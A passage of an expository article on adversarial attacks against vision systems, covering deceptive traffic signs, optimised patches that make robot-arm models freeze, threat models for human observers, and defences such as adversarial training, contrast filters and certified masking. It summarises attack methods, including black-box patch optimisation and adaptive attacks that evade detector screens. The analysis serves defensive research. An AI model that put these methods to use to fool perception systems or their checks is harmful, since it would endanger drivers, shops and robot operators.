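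This is difficult, though, because the driver and the camera see the sign from nearly the same angle. If the camera is half a metre to one side of the driver's eyes, their lines of sight to a sign straight ahead differ by about 1.4 degrees at 20 metres and 5.7 degrees at 5 metres. The sign would have to change within that narrow range, and some other people on the road would see the wrong picture. A driver approaching on a bend might see the picture change.

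The same researchers also altered logos and made custom signs so that a classifier would mistake them for traffic signs. These are closer to disguised examples, because people see a logo. In drive-by tests with a camera mounted on a vehicle, these signs and altered traffic signs both succeeded more than 90% of the time. That figure doesn't apply to the lenticular signs. The tests used the researchers' own recognition system, which looked for circles in each video frame and passed them to a classifier.

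### From single frames to a working car

Most of these experiments attacked models that researchers had trained themselves or downloaded. Morgulis and colleagues extended the method for making deceptive signs and tried to get closer to the conditions of a working vehicle. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023), they worked without access to the model and tested their signs with a television and in a drive-by experiment.

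An attack's success rate on single frames can differ from its success rate against a car, depending on how the car combines frames. Eykholt and colleagues expected an autonomous car to classify a series of frames and take a majority vote. Suppose that it votes over five frames and that errors in different frames are independent. Voting would then raise the success rate of a strong attack from 85% to about 97% and lower that of a weak one from 30% to about 16%.

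A car might instead remember any sign it has recognised once. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign would then have to fool the car in every frame. With 20 frames and an 85% success rate in each, that would happen only about 4% of the time. But this memory would make it easier to plant a false sign, because a single error could be enough. Real errors aren't independent, since neighbouring frames look alike, so these figures only illustrate the difference. A result such as 84.8% of frames therefore isn't enough to work out how often a particular car would make a dangerous mistake.

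### Ordinary-looking patches and robot arms

Recent work has moved from image classifiers to models that control robots. A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and a written instruction, such as "pick up the cup", and outputs the movements of a robot arm. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, August 2026) used a diffusion model to make patches designed to make such an arm freeze or move wrongly.

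They start with an ordinary picture, add some noise and remove it step by step while steering the result towards the attack. To keep the picture natural, they also remove the noise without any steering and use the result as an anchor. At each step $t$, they mix the two versions,

$$z_t^{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,z_t^{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,z_t^{\text{anchor}},$$

where a larger $\alpha$ keeps the patch closer to the ordinary picture. With white-box access, the model's gradient gives the direction for the attack. Without it, the program tries many slightly different patches at every step and observes which ones bring the robot's movements closer to the attacker's choice. By default this takes about 205,000 queries per patch, which is feasible with a copy of the model but probably not with a robot that someone else is using.

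Han and colleagues point out that an ordinary robot action doesn't look like anything. The patch, like the dog on the T-shirt, therefore has no target to resemble and only has to look like something that belongs on the table.

They tested the patches on four sets of simulated tasks. They counted an attack as successful whenever the robot failed its task, so their attack success rate includes failures that would have happened anyway. For comparison, they also ran the tasks without a patch and with an ordinary picture as a patch. The optimised patches were made with black-box access, and these are the failure rates for a model called OpenVLA.

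| Task set | No patch | Ordinary patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 15.3% | 27.0% | 100% |
| Object | 11.6% | 38.0% | 96.0% |
| Goal | 20.8% | 26.0% | 68.0% |
| Long | 46.3% | 67.0% | 80.0% |
| Average | 23.5% | 39.5% | 86.0% |

The ordinary patch alone raised the average failure rate by 16 percentage points. Optimisation added another 46.5 points, so most of the effect comes from the attack. On the long tasks, where the robot already failed two thirds of the time, optimisation added only 13 points. A rival black-box attack made the robot fail 42.3% of the time on average, only slightly more than the 39.5% for an ordinary picture. On a second model, π0-FAST, the optimised patches caused failure every time, compared with 20.8% for the ordinary patch.

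Han and colleagues also found that the robot made the exact movement the attacker wanted in 67.3% of steps with a black-box patch and 25.0% with no patch. This comparison doesn't include the ordinary patch, so it can't show that the optimisation, rather than just the presence of a patch, caused the freezing, though they take it as confirmation of this.

Another set of results, labelled "physical", has an average failure rate of 79.3%. The researchers optimised these patches on a model trained with data from real robots, but seem to have tested them in the same simulator. The failure rate with no patch is the same in both sets, as is the rate with an ordinary patch.

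They did test a real arm on one task, placing a slice of bread in a basket. The arm stopped when they put a printed patch in view of the camera, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. This is good evidence that the attack can survive printing, but they report no success rate and no comparison with an ordinary printed picture. In simulation, the attack also survived very strong image compression, which removes fine detail: OpenVLA still failed 90% of the time.

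Both models are openly available research systems from 2024 and 2025. We can't infer from these results how a commercial robot, or a newer multimodal model that answers questions about images, would respond.

Han and colleagues used six automatic measures, rather than human judges, to assess whether their patches looked natural. They placed eight patches from each method in ten scenes, and on these measures their patches came closer to the unpatched scenes than those of three earlier attacks. Fazlija and colleagues had found that such measures often don't match people's judgments. Some of the six also give better scores to inconspicuous patches, whether or not they look like objects. For example, a blank grey square would get a perfect score on total variation inside the patch.

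## What should a threat model assume about human observers?

A patch on a robot's table has to look natural only if someone is there to see it. Researchers state assumptions like this in a threat model, which covers what an attacker knows, can change and must avoid. Most research on adversarial examples has assumed that attackers must keep pixel changes small, which is convenient for researchers but true of few real attackers.

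### Why researchers limited pixel distance

A limit on pixel distance saves researchers from asking people to label every attacked image, because the original label should still apply after a small change. According to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), Goodfellow and colleagues intended this setup as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solutions would carry over to other problems.

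A fixed limit also makes results comparable, since two groups that both let attackers change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 have set the same task. It defines exactly which images an attacker can make, which the proofs behind certified defences require. "Looks natural" is too vague for such a proof. By July 2018, well over fifty papers on defences had used roughly the same rules.

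Robustness is hard to measure because finding the most damaging change within the limit is computationally hard in general. A good score may therefore only mean that the attack was weak. Gilmer and colleagues cite three studies that together showed 18 published defences were less robust than originally reported.

### Do attackers need small changes?

Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling example of a real product or service whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody could detect. A subtle change may be easier to deny or may go undiscovered for longer. But an attacker who fails with a subtle change can usually try an obvious one.

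The usual example is a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that someone who wants to cause a crash could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. In another example, someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to get past software that recognises copyrighted video. The viewers are on the attacker's side and will accept a badly cropped picture as long as they can follow the fight.

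Pixel distance is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is almost invisible but changes many pixel values a lot.

An attacker might submit unaltered pictures and hope that the classifier gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call a "test set attack". Many defences against small changes make this attack easier because they make errors on unaltered pictures more common.

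Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with his colleagues on this point and explained why in the same paper. He argued that it matters how easily attackers can find and repeat an error, and not just how many errors there are. Whether a defence is worth its ordinary errors also depends on how often attackers turn up. If a share $p$ of the inputs comes from attackers, the classifier's overall accuracy is

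$$(1-p)\,A_{\text{ordinary}} + p\,A_{\text{attacked}}.$$

Suppose an undefended classifier correctly labels 80% of ordinary images and no attacked ones, while a defended classifier correctly labels 75% of ordinary images and 50% of attacked ones. If $p$ is the share of inputs that are attacks, the two are equally accurate when $5(1-p) = 50p$, or when $p$ is about 9%. Goodfellow cites a real comparison in which this break-even share was 7.1% for one defence.

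### The small change as a minimum test

Researchers who study small changes can reply that their test is a minimum one. An attacker who can make any change that preserves the content can also make a tiny one, so a classifier that fails on tiny changes will also fail against this stronger attacker.

This is a good reason to worry about a classifier that fails the test, but passing it is weak evidence of security. Gilmer and colleagues tested a defence for handwritten digits that had survived many attempts by other researchers to break it under the standard rules. When they changed the background but not the digit or the pixels near it, the classifier got every image wrong. They also drew a line at a random angle across each digit, and typically needed only six tries to cause an error.

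The minimum test also doesn't suit every attacker. Someone with a printed sticker can't make a faint change to every pixel that a camera records. A classifier could fail on faint noise and still resist every sticker, though that isn't safe to assume. The deceptive CIFAR-10 pictures also showed that a classifier may be right to change its answer after a small change to an image.

Goodfellow also defends studying small changes as basic research that may later help with security, a reason that holds even if no attacker uses them.

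### Letting people judge the label

Without a distance limit, someone has to decide what each image shows. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which human judges would decide. Defenders would build classifiers that answered "bird" or "bicycle" or declined to answer. Attackers would receive the complete classifier, including its code, and could submit any image. They would win if every judge agreed that the image clearly showed a bird and the classifier confidently answered "bicycle", or the reverse.

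A single such image would break a defence. A classifier could abstain on any attacked image, but to qualify it had to correctly label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images. The organisers would offer a prize for breaking a defence, and the first defence to survive for 90 days after that would win half the prize money.

A disguised adversarial example could win this contest. A photograph of a bird with a traffic light pasted into it would count, even if it looked edited, as long as the judges all called it a bird and the classifier called it a bicycle. A picture of a bird perched on a bicycle would presumably not count, because the judges had to reject ambiguous pictures.

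The organisers began with a warm-up that used three known attacks. Two changed pixel values, and the third moved and rotated the picture. An undefended network that was accurate on ordinary pictures got only 1.6% right under one of the pixel attacks. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a network that scored 100% against all three attacks. The organisers wrote in April 2020 that they were checking this result and preparing the full contest, according to the copy of the project page in Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*.

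The full contest apparently never opened. Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, an index entry from December 2025, lists the last change to the project's code as September 2020. The warm-up results can't replace the full contest's results, because defenders knew the attacks in advance and the organisers expected some to build defences that worked only against those attacks. A separate contest, described in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021), used 15,000 ImageNet pictures and aimed to find more realistic ways to generate unrestricted attacks.

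### Four kinds of observer

The contest's judges only had to name what they saw, but people near a working camera may have a different task or none. Gilmer and colleagues describe a group trying to get past face-recognition cameras used to detect banned people. If nobody guards the entrance, the group can wear anything that fools the cameras. If guards watch for covered faces and odd behaviour, the group needs disguises that look like real faces, though they can be anyone's.

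In another case, the attacker has to impersonate a particular person whom the system lets in. If a guard compares the attacker's face with the photograph that the system matched, the attacker has to convince both the guard and the classifier that he is that person. A good mask would then be more useful than patterned glasses that fool only the software.

The table sets out four situations, using the three human tests of naming the picture, noticing the feature and spotting an alteration.

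| Who looks | What the attack must achieve with people | What the attacker may change | What an evaluation should report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nothing | Anything the camera can see | Success of the best attack found, including crude ones |
| Someone passing by | They don't notice the feature, or see no reason to question it | Anything that would look normal in that place | How many unwarned people notice or question it, compared with an ordinary object |
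| An operator checking the label | They accept the classifier's wrong answer | Anything that fools both the operator and the classifier | Success against both together, and how often the operator rejects correct labels |
| An investigator looking for tampering | They find no alteration, or accept an innocent explanation | Only things that leave no convincing evidence | Detection by trained people with time, tools and originals, and how often they suspect honest cases |

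### One checkout, four observers

Suppose that a self-checkout weighs loose fruit and vegetables and uses a camera to identify them. A thief puts a sticker on a bag of cherries so that the camera identifies them as potatoes, which are cheaper. Whether the theft succeeds can depend on who sees the bag and what they notice.

If nobody is watching, the thief's only constraint is that the cherries have to be on the scale. The sticker can be conspicuous, and the thief may not even need one, because laying a few potatoes over the cherries could work just as well. Testing only disguised stickers would therefore underestimate the risk.

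If an assistant walks past every few minutes, a garish sticker might attract attention, while one that looked like a grower's label probably wouldn't. The thief can design the label from scratch, so its pixel distance from any other image doesn't matter. To test the label, researchers could have people shop at a mock checkout and later ask what they noticed about the next customer's fruit. Warning participants to look for editing, as in the study of six attacks, would make the test too strict, and asking them to name only the main subject, as in the carrier study, would make it too lenient.

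If an assistant at the checkout has to check every picture against its label, the disguise hardly helps, because the assistant sees cherries, reads "potatoes" and rejects the sale. This check should catch attacks that leave the subject easy to name. To get past it, the thief would have to make the cherries look like potatoes to the assistant too, and the result would no longer be an adversarial example in the usual sense. It would be easier to get organic cherries labelled as ordinary ones, since people can't tell the two apart by eye.

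How much the check helps depends on how often it happens. Suppose the sticker fools the camera 60% of the time and the assistant wrongly approves 5% of those sales. The thief then succeeds 3% of the time if the assistant checks every sale, but about 54% of the time if the assistant checks one sale in ten at random. If the checkout calls the assistant only when the classifier's confidence is low, the assistant never sees the sales that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence.

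A shop that keeps losing cherries might ask an investigator to review the recordings. The investigator knows what to look for and can compare the sticker with the grower's real labels, so they would probably detect a printed disguise. An ordinary object that happened to mislead the camera, as the traffic light did in the bee photograph, would be harder to identify as tampering. If the thief had put a lemon beside the cherries, they could say they were just buying a lemon. The investigator arrives too late to prevent the first theft but may prevent many later ones, so a threat model should also consider how long an attack is likely to stay in use.

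### Training on attacked images

The shop could also make the classifier harder to fool, but some defences only work against attacks that look a certain way. A demanding test uses an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and optimises against it.

Norm-bounded adversarial training prepares a model for faint changes. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, tested it on detectors that find people in pictures. They measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls if the detector misses people or reports people who aren't there. One detector, trained against changes of up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, scored 96 on unaltered pictures and 93 or 94 under two attacks that used faint noise. It scored between 10 and 55 against visible patches and patterned clothing.

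These attacks were adaptive. The same detector did far better on videos of people wearing real clothes that other researchers had made to fool an undefended detector. It scored 99 and 100 against two patterns in those videos, compared with 29 and 40 against the adaptive attacks. The adaptive tests used computer-generated people, which may explain part of the difference, but a defender who had seen only the video results would have been much too confident.

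Casper and colleagues instead trained a network on visible features to tell similar classes apart. They used five pairs of classes, such as lions and tigers, and made sets of 1,024 pictures split evenly between the two classes. They attacked half of the pictures so that the network couldn't use the presence of a patch as a clue. The network's accuracy rose by an average of 42 percentage points across the five pairs and three kinds of attack. The average gain was 60 points for patches, 32 for region attacks and 33 for channel attacks.

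This is encouraging, but the task was much easier than choosing among 1,000 classes. Casper and colleagues don't describe a new attack on the retrained network, so the attacker apparently couldn't adapt. They also don't mention testing the network on pictures kept out of training, or say whether the features were disguised.

Some gains are also puzzlingly large. If the network already labelled the unattacked half correctly, its accuracy would start at 50% or more and couldn't rise by more than 50 points. But for four of the five pairs, the gain for patches was between 60 and 69 points. The accuracy figures may cover only the attacked pictures.

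### Blurring strong contrasts

Zhang and colleagues also built a filter to catch the attacks that adversarial training misses. They had found that the patterns of two common attacks contained stronger contrasts than ordinary parts of a photograph, from fine detail up to fairly broad shapes. Their filter makes a greyscale copy of the picture and divides it into blocks of four pixels, with values $a$ and $b$ above $c$ and $d$. For each block, it computes

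$$\tfrac12(b+d-a-c), \qquad \tfrac12(c+d-a-b), \qquad \tfrac12(a+d-b-c).$$

The filter measures contrast horizontally, vertically and diagonally. It takes the square root of the sum of the squared measurements and averages this over neighbouring blocks. If the average exceeds a threshold, the filter blurs that part of the original picture. It repeats the process at coarser scales, then passes the blurred picture to the detector.

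For example, a block with values of 0.2 on the left and 0.8 on the right has a contrast of 0.6. The threshold at the finest scale is 0.17, so the filter would blur an area full of such blocks. With values of 0.45 and 0.55, the contrast is 0.1 and the filter would leave the area alone. The result doesn't depend on whether people see a dog, a slogan or a meaningless pattern. But a disguise with soft colours and few sharp edges can help an attacker indirectly. The filter may also blur an ordinary checked shirt, but the detector can usually still find the person wearing it.

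The table shows average precision when the attacker could adapt to each defence. NAPGuard is a separate model that looks for patches so that the program can hide them from the detector.

| Attack | Adversarial training alone | With NAPGuard | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square patch | 55.5 | 82.1 | 88.0 |
| Pattern on a T-shirt | 9.6 | 36.8 | 62.0 |
| Pattern all over the clothes | 29.1 | 27.6 | 70.1 |
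| Camouflage clothes | 39.6 | 41.3 | 54.6 |

The filter helped least against the camouflage clothes, the only one of the four attacks meant to look natural. The attacker had to use four camouflage colours, which limited the contrast. Without adversarial training, a detector with the filter scored only 4.7 against these clothes. Adding the filter to YOLOv8, another adversarially trained detector, raised its score against them only from 51.4 to 53.1.

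Zhang and colleagues also tested five natural-looking patches that Hu and colleagues had made with a GAN, and the defended detector scored between 89.6 and 92.7. But nobody seems to have re-optimised these patches to evade the filter. Zhang and colleagues also don't give scores for the patches without the defence, so they may have had little effect anyway. The camouflage clothes better show what happens when an attacker adapts to the defence and also tries to make the attack look natural.

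They argue that an attacker who keeps contrasts low enough to evade the filter can make only small pixel changes, which adversarial training can handle. Their proof shows only the converse, that if no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$, the contrast of the change at scale $i$ is at most $2^i\epsilon$. Low-contrast changes can still be large. For example, painting a large area in one shade of grey could change every pixel in it a great deal while adding almost no contrast, except at the edges. The adaptive tests support combining the two defences, but the proof doesn't show that together they cover every attack.

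### Guarantees that ignore appearance

A certified patch defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a certain size can change the classifier's output on particular images. In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) assume the attacker knows everything about the defence and can put anything inside one square, anywhere in the picture. The guarantee therefore holds whether the patch looks to people like a crane, a traffic light or random noise.

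Suppose someone has added a patch to a photograph of a dog. The defence covers parts of the picture with blank masks that are large enough, and close enough together, that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it is.

1. The program applies each mask in turn and records the classifier's answers. If they all agree, it returns that answer.
2. If they disagree, it takes each answer that differs from the most common one, keeps the mask that produced it and adds every possible second mask.
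3. If the answer stays the same under all the second masks, the program returns it. Otherwise it discards it.
4. If it has discarded every minority answer, it returns the most common answer from the first round.

The guarantee holds if the classifier recognises the dog in the original photograph under every possible pair of masks. One of the first masks hides the patch completely, so the classifier keeps answering "dog" whatever second mask the program adds. If another first mask leaves the patch visible and the classifier answers "cat", one of the second masks will cover the patch and change the answer to "dog". The program then discards "cat", as it would any wrong answer. Even if "cat" was the most common answer in the first round, the program still tests "dog" as a minority answer and returns it.

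On ImageNet, the defended classifier got 83.9% of ordinary images right. For 62.1% of images, Xiang and colleagues could also prove that no square patch covering 2% of the picture (about 32 pixels across in a 224-pixel-wide image) would change the correct answer. The patches that Casper and colleagues made cover just over 6% of the image, so the 62.1% doesn't apply to them. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which adapts the method to classifiers that give one picture several labels, notes that larger patches require larger masks. Larger masks hide more of the subject, so the guarantee will usually hold for fewer images.

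Xiang and colleagues also consider other patch shapes and images with two patches. But the guarantee doesn't cover attacks that change a whole scene, like the concept attack on the corgi, or recolour an entire object, like the turtle. Checking the guarantee for an image requires its correct label, so the 62.1% is an estimate of how well the defence would perform in use and can't show whether a particular new photograph is protected.

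The size limit can be more realistic when people might notice the attack. At an unattended checkout, a thief could use a larger sticker than the defence allows for. If people walk past, a larger sticker is more likely to attract attention, so the thief may stay within the limit.

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that the original method certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of traffic-sign images for two networks, because ordinary networks misclassified the masked signs. Training the networks on masked pictures raised this to 53.5% and 60.0%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 0.6 and 2.4 points. The paper also reports a test with actual patches, but these were made to fool the undefended networks, so the test wasn't adaptive. The certified figures cover any patch of the assumed size, including one made by an attacker who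 knows the defence. Checking whether an image could be certified took 666 runs of the network.

*CertMask* (2025) is another certified defence that uses masks. *MRCert* (2026) addresses pictures that already contain a patch when they reach a working system, and claims to be the first mask-based defence that can guarantee the recovered label for them.

### A second model or a person

A defender can also add a second model to check the picture. In adaptive tests of one such model, NAPGuard, the attacker added a term to the loss to keep it from reacting. NAPGuard still helped a lot against square patches, but not against patterns that covered all the clothes. Casper and colleagues had used an auxiliary classifier in much the same way to make their disguises. If an attacker can compute the second model's gradient, adding that model to the loss may be no harder than adding any other term.

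Nobody had optimised the six image attacks to get past GPT-4o, so the test of GPT-4o as a screen was non-adaptive. An attacker could presumably try many versions of an image on a similar model and keep those it accepted.

People are harder to optimise against than classifiers because an attacker can't compute a gradient for them and they answer slowly. The organisers of the bird-and-bicycle contest planned to accept at most ten attacks a day from each team because people would have to judge them. But an attacker doesn't need much feedback to choose the most ordinary-looking of twenty stickers. In the tests where people named the main subject or rated how natural an image looked, the researchers had already made the images, so none of these tests measured how well an attacker could adapt to a human check.

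Sending suspicious pictures to a person also gives attackers a new way to disrupt the system. Xiang and colleagues point out that if a defence can only raise an alarm, an attacker can trigger the alarm constantly and stop the system from giving any answers. A shop might then have to call an assistant for every sale, and a fully autonomous car may have no person available to check the pictures.
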